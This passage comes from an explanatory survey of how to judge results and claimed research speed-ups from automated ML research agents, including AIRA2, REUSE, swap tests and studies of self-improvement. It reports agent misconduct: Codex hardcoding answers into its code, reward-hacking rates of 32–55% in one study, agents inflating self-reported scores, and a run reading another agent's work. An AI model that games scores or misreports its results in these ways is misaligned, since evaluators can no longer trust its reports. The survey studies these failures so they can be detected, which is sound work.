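The other condition comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which pressure does the most good when the work that raises the score also makes the unmeasured work easier. A better architecture for ImageNet could help with many other image tasks, but learning to write the longer, more decorated answers that Arena voters prefer does little for accuracy or reliability. A broad benchmark makes work that carries over to other tasks more likely, since a trick that helps with one type of item adds little to the total.

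SWE-bench Verified met neither condition well by the time scores approached 80%. It had faulty tests and leaked solutions, and code could pass its tests without being code that maintainers would accept.

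## Judging gains found by automated research agents

Suppose a research agent found the new method in the invented example. A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and evaluates machine learning experiments in a loop, often without human supervision. The 3-point gain could then be the best result from several hundred overnight attempts to raise the same score.

### How the loop works

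Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, describe a typical loop. A person gives the agent a dataset, a scoring program and a file that it may edit. After that:

1. The agent proposes one change and edits the file.
2. It runs the new version, which may involve training a model, and computes the score.
3. It keeps the change if the score improved and otherwise restores the previous version.
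4. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out or about 15 experiments bring no improvement.

More elaborate agents keep many candidate solutions and choose which one to build on next. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a search policy and compares greedy, tree-based and evolutionary versions. A complicated policy may not help much. *FML-bench* (2026) tested six agents on 18 research problems and found that complexity alone did not guarantee strong results.

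Automated research agents can run more trials than human researchers. *MLEvolve* (2026) allows its agent up to 500 search steps in 12 hours on each task. In the invented example, picking the best of 20 similar variants could create a false gain of about 2.3 points. With 500 variants, the false gain could be about 3.7 points, which is more than the measured gain.

The loop also optimises a single score directly. It keeps every change that passes its rule, including those a human researcher may reject because they raised the score for a bad reason.

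Evaluators can restart an agent without any memory of earlier runs, whereas people can't forget test scores they have seen. Evaluators can also repeat the agent's whole search or control exactly what information it receives. A restart must also remove the agent's access to work from other runs. Askarbekuly and colleagues found that one run had read another agent's unfinished solution, and that some runs had saved notes for later ones. They discarded the affected runs from their second experiment and gave each new run a fresh copy of the project.

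### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

MLE-bench consists of 75 Kaggle competitions. An agent trains a model for each one and submits predictions, which are compared with the human competitors' results to determine whether they would have earned a medal. Toledo and colleagues raised the medal rate on a smaller version of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7% by improving how the agent searches for solutions and edits them.

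The agent cannot see test scores during the search, so it normally submits the candidate with the best validation score. Toledo and colleagues tried choosing the submission by its test score instead. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. The choice among finished candidates therefore mattered at least as much as the 8-point improvement in the search.

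This gap of 9 to 13 points is better read as an upper limit on how much choosing better among the same candidates could add than as a pure measure of overfitting. Choosing by test score also favours candidates that were lucky on the test items, so medal rates would rise somewhat even if the agent had never overused its validation data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues give several causes of the gap:

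- Agents reported their own scores and could inflate them without improving the model.
- The same validation data guided the search and decided the final submission.
- Bugs in the scoring code inflated some scores, and software sometimes extracted the wrong score from an agent's output.
- Agents split the data at random for each candidate, so an easy split could make a weak candidate look strong.

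Random splits also make the scores of similar variants differ more by chance. On the same items, those scores tend to rise and fall together. If each of 500 equally good variants were tested on its own random draw of 500 items, the best would look about 6.2 points better than it really was, compared with 3.7 points if they all shared the same items. The effect would be smaller in practice, because splits of one dataset overlap.

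The remedy in *AIRA2* is called Hidden Consistent Evaluation:

1. The researchers split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. Every candidate uses the same split.
2. A program outside the agent's environment scores each candidate on the search data. The agent sees the score but not the correct answers.
3. When the search ends, the researchers submit the candidate that scores best on the selection data.

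They tested the protocol on 30 MLE-bench tasks, measuring the agent's average percentile among the competitors.

| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the protocol | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The standard errors are about 4 points, so the benefit is clearly larger than chance would produce. The paper's text gives slightly smaller effects (13.0 and 18.4 points) than its results table. Without the protocol, two more days of searching brought no improvement.

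Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the agent was overfitting to the search data. If it had been, choosing the submission by its score on that data should have made test results worse as the search went on. Test results kept improving, and choosing by the untouched selection data instead made little difference. They conclude that unreliable measurement caused most of what earlier researchers called overfitting. The experiment supports this, but it changed the splits and the scoring together, so it can't separate the effect of lucky splits from that of self-reported scores. They also warn that real overfitting may appear when agents get more computing power.

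The paper's main comparison with other agents illustrates the earlier checks on computing power and metrics. Its strongest agent reached a percentile of 81.5 after 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for the best rival, but it used eight graphics processors and the rival used one. After three hours, when it had used the same 24 processor-hours as the rival, its percentile was 71.7. The rival also won medals in more runs (78.9% against 72.2%), though far fewer of its medals were gold. However, the *AIRA2* agent had a disadvantage in that it trained on only 80% of the data that its rivals could use.

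A control with equal computing power is more informative. After 72 hours, eight processors making separate attempts from scratch reached a percentile of 65.2, while eight building on one another's solutions reached 76.0. Picking the best of many independent attempts therefore does not fully explain the higher result.

### Compressing a method into 32 tokens

If a score depends on peculiarities of the validation items, a short description of the method should not be enough to reproduce it. Bertran and colleagues tested this idea with three agents:

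1. An explorer searches for a good model, using validation scores as feedback.
2. A compressor reads the record of the search and describes the method in at most 32 tokens.
3. A reproducer starts fresh with that description, the training data and some starter code. It gets no validation data and none of the explorer's code.

They ran the test on eight datasets of tables, images, text and other data. Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a reproducer tried to match it. With 32 tokens, reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it at 38 of 41 such checkpoints. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the short descriptions left out important details.

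In one case, the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices in designing and training a language model. Reproducers given a 16-token description matched the explorer's performance on new data. An eight-token description left out the batch size and other settings, and performance fell sharply. Reproducers given no description matched only the explorer's first attempt, so the 16 tokens carried useful information.

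Such short descriptions work because they rely on the reproducer's extensive knowledge of machine learning, which lets one word specify a whole optimizer. But that knowledge, unlike that of the imaginary referee described earlier, includes techniques that became popular after CIFAR-10 and ImageNet appeared. The test can therefore show that this search added little overfitting, but it can't rule out overfitting that was already part of common practice.

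The theory is the same as for any short description. With at most $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the reproducer's validation score on $n$ items is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln|V| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 6 points with 50,000 items and 62 points with 500. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since it allows for every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. It also applies only to the reproducer's model. The evidence that the explorer's model did not overfit comes from the experiment.

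### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues also restricted what the explorer could learn. The Ladder described earlier publishes a rounded score after a clear improvement. Their version returns a single bit, so the explorer learns only whether the new model beat the best one so far.

After a fixed number of queries $T$, the explorer's information about the validation data consists of the positions of the improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the number of possible histories up to the $j$-th improvement is at most

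$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}.$$

If the researchers allow 50 queries and seven improvements, about 14 million histories are possible by the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation items, the guaranteed margin of error grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With the 500 items of the invented example, the margin would grow from 7.5 to 14.9 points, so the guarantee would again be too weak to confirm a 3-point gain.

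On all eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on new data as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on new data by at most 1.9 points. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between very different methods, whose effects were large enough to detect without exact scores. If so, an evaluator can hide the exact scores with little effect on the agents' results.

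### When agents exploit the validation data

The compression test would be of little use if every result passed it, so Bertran and colleagues produced overfitting on purpose. They gave explorers the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks, they also made overfitting easier by using fewer validation examples or adding wrong labels.

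At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on new data. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to come within 5% of the explorer's validation result at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. As a test for the gap between validation and new data, failure to reproduce therefore had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

These figures come from severe overfitting, often by agents that had trained on the validation examples. A small false gain would be much harder to detect. If the new method in the invented example scored 73% on the validation data and a reproducer scored 70%, the difference would be 4% of the explorer's accuracy, so the reproducer would pass even though the entire gain had disappeared.

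False alarms would also matter more if overfitting were rare. If only 5% of an agent's 1,000 results were overfitted, the test would flag all 50 of those and about 89 sound ones, so nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. A failed reproduction is a good reason to investigate a result, but it doesn't prove that the result is false.

Both restrictions also assume that the agent has no other information about the validation data. If the underlying language model memorised some of that data during training, neither a short description nor one-bit feedback removes the advantage this gives. Bertran and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely here, because the explorers improved gradually and very short descriptions failed, but they recommend repeating the test on data newer than the model.

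### REUSE: an error budget for the whole search

Researchers may want to know whether each change an agent kept was a real improvement, not only whether the final system is good. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use "promotion" to mean replacing the current system with a candidate. A promotion is false if the candidate is no better on new data than the system it replaced. They identify three sources of false promotions: selecting the luckiest candidate within a round, testing repeatedly over many rounds, and adaptive dependence, in which earlier results on the evaluation items influence later candidates.

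Ordinary corrections for multiple tests can handle selection and repeated testing, but they assume that the candidates don't depend on the evaluation items. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, deals with all three sources. In each round:

1. The agent proposes $K$ candidates, using separate development data and its record of earlier promotion decisions.
2. An outside program compares each candidate with the current system on a fixed evaluation set, using the sign test on the items where the two disagree.
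3. A candidate passes if its $p$-value is below a limit, and the program promotes the passing candidate with the largest gain.
4. The agent learns which candidate won, if any. It never sees the evaluation scores.

The decisions still reveal something about the evaluation items, so REUSE counts every history of decisions that could have occurred. Before round $t$, if there have been $p$ promotions, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. By round 100, with three promotions and eight candidates per round, there are about 80 million. For any one history, the next candidates don't depend on the evaluation items in any other way, so an ordinary test is valid. The method divides its total allowed error $\alpha$ among all the histories and candidates:

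$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}} \times \frac{1}{t(t+1)} \times \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}.$$

The last two factors make the sum over all rounds and promotions at most $\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the search is a real improvement.

REUSE would reject the invented gain even under the most favourable conditions, with a single candidate in the first round. The budget there is

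$$\frac{0.05}{1 \times 1} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.0125,$$

and the gain's one-sided $p$-value is about 0.05. The table shows how many of the 75 disputed items the new method would have to win at different points in a search.

| Point in the search | Error budget | Wins needed out of 75 | Measured gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, one candidate | 0.0125 | 48 | 4.2 points |
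| Round 1, eight candidates | 0.0016 | 51 | 5.4 points |
| Round 100, eight candidates, after three promotions | $4 \times 10^{-16}$ | 71 | 13.4 points |

These are the most lenient thresholds, because REUSE uses part of each budget to calculate a lower limit for the total improvement. Five hundred items are too few for a long search.

### Results with REUSE

Sun and colleagues tried the method on a task of predicting the type of forest from map data. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the search 30 times under each rule. They used another 50,000 examples, which no rule had access to, to judge whether promotions were real. With 2,000 evaluation items, the results were:

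| Rule for promotion | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if it beats the current one | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| 5% divided equally among all 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

The worst rule in the study, which is not in the table, made false promotions 20.7% of the time. REUSE made none, either here or with 10,000 evaluation items.

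REUSE found much more improvement than equal division, even though it guards against more kinds of error, probably because it uses more of its budget early. In the first round, each candidate gets up to 50 times the error allowance it would get under equal division, and early changes to a simple starting system tend to bring the largest gains. With 10,000 items, equal division nearly caught up, gaining 6.90 points to REUSE's 7.19.

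### How much do agents overfit?

Bertran and colleagues found almost no overfitting in ordinary searches, while Sun and colleagues found that up to a fifth of promotions were false. These findings are compatible because Bertran and colleagues compared a system's validation score with its score on new data, and Sun and colleagues asked whether each small step was an improvement.

A search can take many useless steps and still produce a good system. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the reused evaluation set overstated the final gain by less than half a point under every rule, while most rules produced real gains of 6 to 7 points. The rule that kept the highest score made 75 false promotions, yet its final system was as good as REUSE's. Most of those promotions must have done little harm, or later steps must have made up for them.

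The experiment also gives little evidence that adaptive dependence caused false promotions. Dividing the error budget equally ignores adaptive dependence, yet it also produced no false promotions, perhaps only because its tests were very strict. The majority-vote attack shows that adaptive dependence is a danger in theory, but selection and repeated testing could account for most of the errors here.

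Someone deciding whether to use the agent's final system may therefore only need to test it on new data. The individual steps matter more to a researcher who wants to learn from them. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that if an agent using the simplest rule reports 13 discoveries, two or three of them don't help. Their experiment used one dataset and a weak proposing model, so the proportion could be quite different in other settings.

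### How often agents raise scores without doing the task

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting how it is computed, without doing the intended task. Askarbekuly and colleagues came across it while developing software that uses an automatic transcript to identify which Quran verses someone has recited. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the same instructions and ran each three times. The score measured errors, so lower was better.

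Codex had an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code, but in all three of its runs Codex had written answers to particular recordings into its code. Claude Code did this in none of its three runs. The instructions did not forbid writing in answers, and at that stage the researchers had no held-out test.

In a second experiment, the researchers held back 107 of the 258 recordings, told the agents they had done so, removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from one another. Neither agent hardcoded any answers in six further runs. The researchers made all four changes at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

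Codex's tenfold lead also disappeared on the held-out recordings. Codex was still somewhat better at finding and separating verses, with an error of 0.085 compared with 0.121. But its average total error was worse, at 0.251 compared with 0.121, because one run failed to reject a recording that wasn't a recitation. The test had only two such recordings, so one mistake added 0.5 to that run's error. Even without any hardcoded answers, two Codex runs had about ten times as much error on the held-out recordings as on the recordings the agent had worked with.

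Three runs per agent are far too few to estimate how often an agent hardcodes answers. An agent that does so in 37% of runs would still do it in all three about 5% of the time, and an agent that does so in 63% of runs would avoid it in all three just as often. Askarbekuly and colleagues therefore describe their results as facts about these runs, not as lasting traits of the two products.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, measured reward hacking in a system that rewrites its own research agent. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The researchers then placed these programs inside full training runs to see how much of the measured speed-up remained. Out of 38 combinations of program and training run, the rates of reward hacking were:

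| Agent | Rate |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Version accepted at step 47 | 39% |
| Final version, accepted at step 85 | 32% |
| Agent developed by people | 39% |

The fall from 55% to 32% amounts to about nine combinations. If the combinations were independent, the difference would be roughly two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The final version leads the human-developed agent by only about three combinations, which could easily be chance.

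The drop is still interesting because the system never selected agents for avoiding reward hacking. It selected them by their results on private data, which the agents couldn't optimise directly, and this may have favoured solutions with less reward hacking. In the final version, every coding prompt also included a reminder that private data would decide the score. Srikanth and colleagues don't identify which change caused the drop. They work for Weco AI, the company that develops the agent, so an independent replication would be useful.

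These rates depend heavily on the task and the opportunities it offers, so averaging them would not give a typical rate for research agents. The 38 overfitted checkpoints in Bertran and colleagues' experiment are an even worse guide to a typical rate, because the researchers had encouraged overfitting. But even the lowest rate in the table is nearly one in three, so a reader shouldn't assume that a score from an unsupervised search reflects the intended work.

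### The order of checks for an agent's result

Evaluators can save effort by starting with cheap checks that could invalidate everything else:

1. **Inspect the final system and its scoring.** Find out whether it does the intended task and whether a program outside the agent's control computed the score. If the system contains stored answers, its score on those items has no value as evidence.
2. **Read the log of the search.** Count all the candidates, including failures, and record what the agent saw after each test. Five hundred trials with full scores call for stronger evidence than one planned comparison.
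3. **Test the first and last systems on fresh items.** Neither the agent nor the rule that chose the final system should have used these items. Confirming a 3-point gain takes about 1,300 of them.
4. **Give the old method the same resources.** Let the same agent spend an equal budget on improving the old method, since an unequal search can create a gain in the same way as unequal tuning.
5. **Restart and repeat.** Run the whole search several times from a clean start to see how often it finds a gain. A fresh agent can also try to rebuild the method from a short description.
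6. **Test individual changes if the claim depends on them.** Use a method like REUSE during the search, or test each change afterwards on new items, with a correction for the number of changes.

An evaluator who can run only one of the more demanding checks should usually test on fresh items, because that one test can reveal lucky selection, adaptive overfitting and stored answers. It won't reveal a flaw in the scoring program if the same program marks the fresh items, so the evaluator should inspect the scoring first.

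## Judging claims that research itself has become faster or better

The checks on an agent's result show whether its 73% method is better than the 70% one. A better method is weak evidence that the agent has become better at research or that machine learning now advances faster, because an agent that never changes can also find one.

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined work on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system uses its improvements to produce further ones. They distinguish product claims, which are about the final system, from process claims, which are about the way of improving systems. The improver, the part that proposes changes, may be an agent's code, its instructions or a trained model, and some systems can rewrite it.

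### Five claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the one the loop started from | A test on tasks that played no part in choosing changes, with a grader that doesn't share the errors of the one used during development |
| Accumulation | Performance keeps rising over successive rounds | The same independent test after several rounds |
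| Repeatability | The loop also brings gains when someone runs it again from the start | At least two full reruns, each with an independent test, and the spread between them |
| Better improver | A later improver produces larger gains than an earlier one | A swap test, in which both improvers start from the same system with the same budget |
| Compounding | The improver's advantage keeps growing | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

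One claim can hold without the others. A loop may produce an overall gain every time someone reruns it, even if some rounds produce none. An improver may get better while its gains shrink, because a system that already scores close to 100% has little room to improve. Many useful loops have a fixed improver but can still support the claims of a better product, accumulation and repeatability.

An independent grader still needs to check any apparent improvement in what research produces. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a model that trained against its own judge. The share of its answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers.

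Testing after every round can show how uneven the gains are. Over three rounds, a system for reading heart recordings cut its error rate on the data that guided it from 39.6% to 21.3%. On seven outside benchmarks, it gained 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points in the three rounds, and its results on three of those benchmarks got worse in the last round.

### The swap test

Suppose the agent in the invented example works on the 70% method for two rounds. It raises the method's score by 1 point in the first round, rewrites its own instructions, and then raises the score by another 4 points in the second round, to 75%. The larger second gain looks like evidence that the new instructions made the agent better at research.

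But suppose the change the agent kept in the first round repaired an error log, making every later experiment more informative. Any agent would then gain 4 points from the repaired system, including the same agent with its old instructions. The score has risen by 5 points, although the improver is no better than before.

Let $g(s, I)$ be the expected gain when improver $I$ works on system $s$ with a fixed budget. The difference between the two rounds has two parts:

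$$g(s_2,I_2)-g(s_1,I_1)=\underbrace{g(s_2,I_2)-g(s_2,I_1)}_{\text{better improver}}+\underbrace{g(s_2,I_1)-g(s_1,I_1)}_{\text{easier starting point}}.$$

In the example, the 3-point difference comes entirely from the easier starting point. An ordinary run can't show this, because the original agent never receives the repaired system.

| Agent and starting system | Gain if only the system became easier to improve | Gain if only the agent became better |
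|---|---|---|
| Original agent, original system (seen in the run) | 1 point | 1 point |
| Rewritten agent, repaired system (seen in the run) | 4 points | 4 points |
| Rewritten agent, original system (swap) | 1 point | 4 points |
| Original agent, repaired system (swap) | 4 points | 1 point |

More runs of the same kind would only measure the top two rows more precisely, and those rows are identical under both explanations.

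The starting systems in a swap test must be identical copies, because two systems can both score 70% while only one has a working error log. Chen, Zhu and Zheng rejected two published comparisons for this reason. In one, the later improver included parts of earlier solutions.

MetaRSI, a system that updates its own improver, passed such a test. Its developers gave the original and updated improvers each a copy of the same released system and the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points, and the updated one added 7.2.

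A more common experiment runs the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a full run. However, the two runs soon reach different systems, so the experiment doesn't show that the later improver would beat the earlier one if both started from the same system.

### A better agent that may not be a better improver

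Srikanth and colleagues' self-rewriting research agent shows how much the evidence for these claims can differ within one project. In eight days, their system proposed 99 rewrites of the agent and accepted seven. The agent's grade on private data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a production agent the company had developed over two years.

The seven acceptances are weak evidence on their own. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop trying 99 useless changes and keeping each one that beats the best score so far would accept about four by luck, if the score errors were independent. Two further runs of the system accepted two and four rewrites. The evidence that the product improved comes from four benchmarks that had no influence on the search. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on them.

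It is less clear whether the gains accumulated. The version accepted at step 47 did better than the final version on two of the four benchmarks, so the later rewrites didn't help everywhere.

Srikanth and colleagues also ran a swap test, which they call an ignition test. The step-47 agent and the production agent each made three 50-step attempts to improve the same starting agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The researchers report the result as inconclusive and say more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

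A rough calculation shows why. If the final gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the number of runs of each improver needed to detect a 1-point advantage with 80% power is

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 1.5^2}{1^2} \approx 35.$$

Each of these runs is a complete search.

The eight-day run depended on the two years of human work that it appears to outpace, because the production agent itself proposed the rewrites. Comparing the two periods is therefore not a fair way to judge whether research has become faster.

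### What 114 studies reported

To find out how often researchers provide such evidence, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for preprints whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement or a close variant. Of the 173 records they found, 114 described an improvement loop that the researchers had run and evaluated, and 90 of these called their own system recursive self-improvement.

Of the 90 studies, 54 (60%) tested the final system on tasks that had not been used for any selection, and 20 (22%) independently tested two or more reruns of the loop. Half claimed that gains accumulated, and 27 of those 45 tested the system at several points along the way.

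Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, and the proposed process did better in 22. But only 4 compared an earlier improver with a later one using identical starting systems and a matched budget. In one of those 4, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), the improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

These counts describe what authors reported, and a missing test doesn't mean that a loop failed. They also depend on the coding. A language model proposed the first set of codes, and people checked only part of them. When a human independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 disagreements. The checked sample gives a less favourable picture:

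| Feature of the study | All 90 | 22 with human-checked codes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the product on tasks unused for selection | 60% | 45% |
| Independently tests two or more reruns | 22% | 14% |
| Presents a wider scope than it tests | 30% | 55% |

The figure of 4 in 26 is more reliable in one respect, because a second person independently coded every comparison of improvers. But it covers few studies, and its 95% interval runs from 6% to 34%. The search also misses similar work that doesn't use the search phrase. Among 20 established works, most of them outside the search, eight claimed a better improver and only STOP ran the matched comparison.

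### From research tasks to research questions

A laboratory could have an agent that passes all of these tests and still not produce research faster. The tests use scored tasks, but much of a researcher's job is deciding what to test and whether the result means anything.

In *RSI-Forge*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to bring scored tasks closer to real research. They used AI agents to turn published papers from 18 fields into 210 tasks, each with a simple starting solution and an automatic scorer. A separate agent reimplemented each paper's method as a baseline. In one task on estimating weather, the starting solution had an error of 1.786 and the reimplemented method had an error of 1.390.

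Four models then made three successive attempts at 120 of the tasks, building each time on the code and notes from the previous attempt. On 68 tasks, at least one model beat the reimplemented method at least once. A model labelled 95% of the winning sessions as involving more than parameter tuning, though no human checked those labels.

Wang and colleagues say this doesn't establish an advance on the original research problems, because they simplified the tasks to fit a small computing budget. The baseline may also be weaker than the published method, since it had to beat the starting solution but didn't have to reproduce the paper's reported performance. The standard for success is also generous, because a task counts if any of 12 sessions beats the baseline.

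The models' own records of progress were also unreliable. In sessions with usable logs, 44% of the improvements Claude Opus 5 accepted were smaller than the reported standard error, compared with 73% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

An agent does more useful research when people have already defined the goal well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, gave teams of five agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and saw the scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed:

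$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{untrained model's score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{untrained model's score}}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, which discourages methods that help on only some benchmarks.

The gains held, at least in direction, on a benchmark that the agents had not been shown or told about: the top method beat the untrained model there for all ten behaviours. If each result were a coin toss, all ten would succeed about once in a thousand tries. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost every behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. The improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark. An untrained model is also a weak baseline,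 and these results don't show that the agents' methods would beat the best existing treatments.

The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on a proposal, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven behaviours that the proposals covered, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted a single design without seeing any scores, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that this biases the figure upwards and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that agents can search many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour, than that their ideas are better.

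Results were much worse when the agents had to decide what a good answer would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

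The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on narrow data. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

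Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, showed many of the same failures, so a fault in one model or scaffold is a less likely explanation.

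A larger study shows why expert review mattered. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three somewhat older agents wrote 117 computer science papers. An automatic reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, about the same as human conference submissions (5.42). When people also inspected the code and logs, they judged that none of the 117 met the standard of a leading conference. Depending on the agent, the reported results did not match the experiments in 5% to 77% of the papers. Measuring research speed by the number of finished papers would still count all 117.

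### Laboratories' measures of their own speed

AI companies have reasons to watch their own pace of research, and they see work that outsiders can't. Anthropic has reported three results that at first seem to disagree:

- The speed-up that its models achieve on a piece of training code rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.
- The share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.
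- In September 2026, the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling of pace.

All three can be true because research has many parts. If one part takes a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Suppose speeding up code of this kind affects 10% of a project's time. A 3-fold speed-up makes the whole project 1.07 times as fast, and a 52-fold speed-up makes it 1.11 times as fast. The measured speed-up has grown 17-fold, but the project's overall speed has barely changed. The real effect could be even smaller if a laboratory's code is already well optimised and leaves less room for improvement than the test does.

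The share of work that Claude leads has a similar limit. If the 26% measured working time and all of that work became instantaneous, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so research would be $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast. Doubling the pace would require saving half of the total time. Agents may also speed up the work that people still lead, so their total effect could exceed a factor of 1.35. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, which makes the 26% harder to interpret.

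The speed-up on training code is a surrogate for the pace of research, and it would need trial-level surrogacy before anyone could use it to predict that pace. The lack of a sustained doubling is more direct evidence about that pace, but it doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration. Research may also be getting harder, in which case agents could be making a large contribution that only keeps the pace from falling.

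Other published measures are more selective. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, Anthropic's June 2026 post on self-improvement cites Claude's rising success in "open-ended" coding sessions, as judged by a language model. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. One successful project doesn't show how much time agents save on average, or how much time people spend on projects where agents fail.

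### How much faster could research become?

Research could accelerate greatly even if agents can't write good papers on their own. People could choose the questions and build the tests, then let agents search for methods day and night. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose this division of labour, and their results suggest that it already works for some problems. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much progress at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended research and how much comes from raising well-defined scores. If most of it comes from raising scores, the two rejected papers are weak evidence about the pace of progress.

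Agents' abilities are also improving, and experts can underestimate them. Before the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, but none of the agents did. A gain in engineering alone could matter a great deal if engineering is what delays most projects.

The case against starts from the same division of labour, because as agents take over the search, progress depends more on the work left to people. That work includes building tests on which agents can't raise their scores without making the intended improvement. Searches may also slow down. The agents in the alignment study could try many ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures of AI systems may appear only after days of work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that progress on such failures could be slower than progress in capability, where feedback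 is easier to get.

Faster output may also contain more unnoticed mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors, because some of its tasks are hard for people or other agents to check. A laboratory would then trust a wrong result, even if none of its agents had tried to deceive it. The paper does not measure how often this happens, but the 117 papers show that plausible text can hide missing or invented evidence.

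Current evidence supports the claim that research has become faster on problems where results can be scored easily and reliably. The evidence is much weaker for open-ended research, and no experiment described here measures the pace of a whole field. A laboratory could test its own pace more directly by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without agents, then recording the time and computing power each team needs to reach a result that independent experts accept. The comparison should include the time people spend checking failed attempts, and it would need enough projects to distinguish the agents' effect from ordinary differences between projects.
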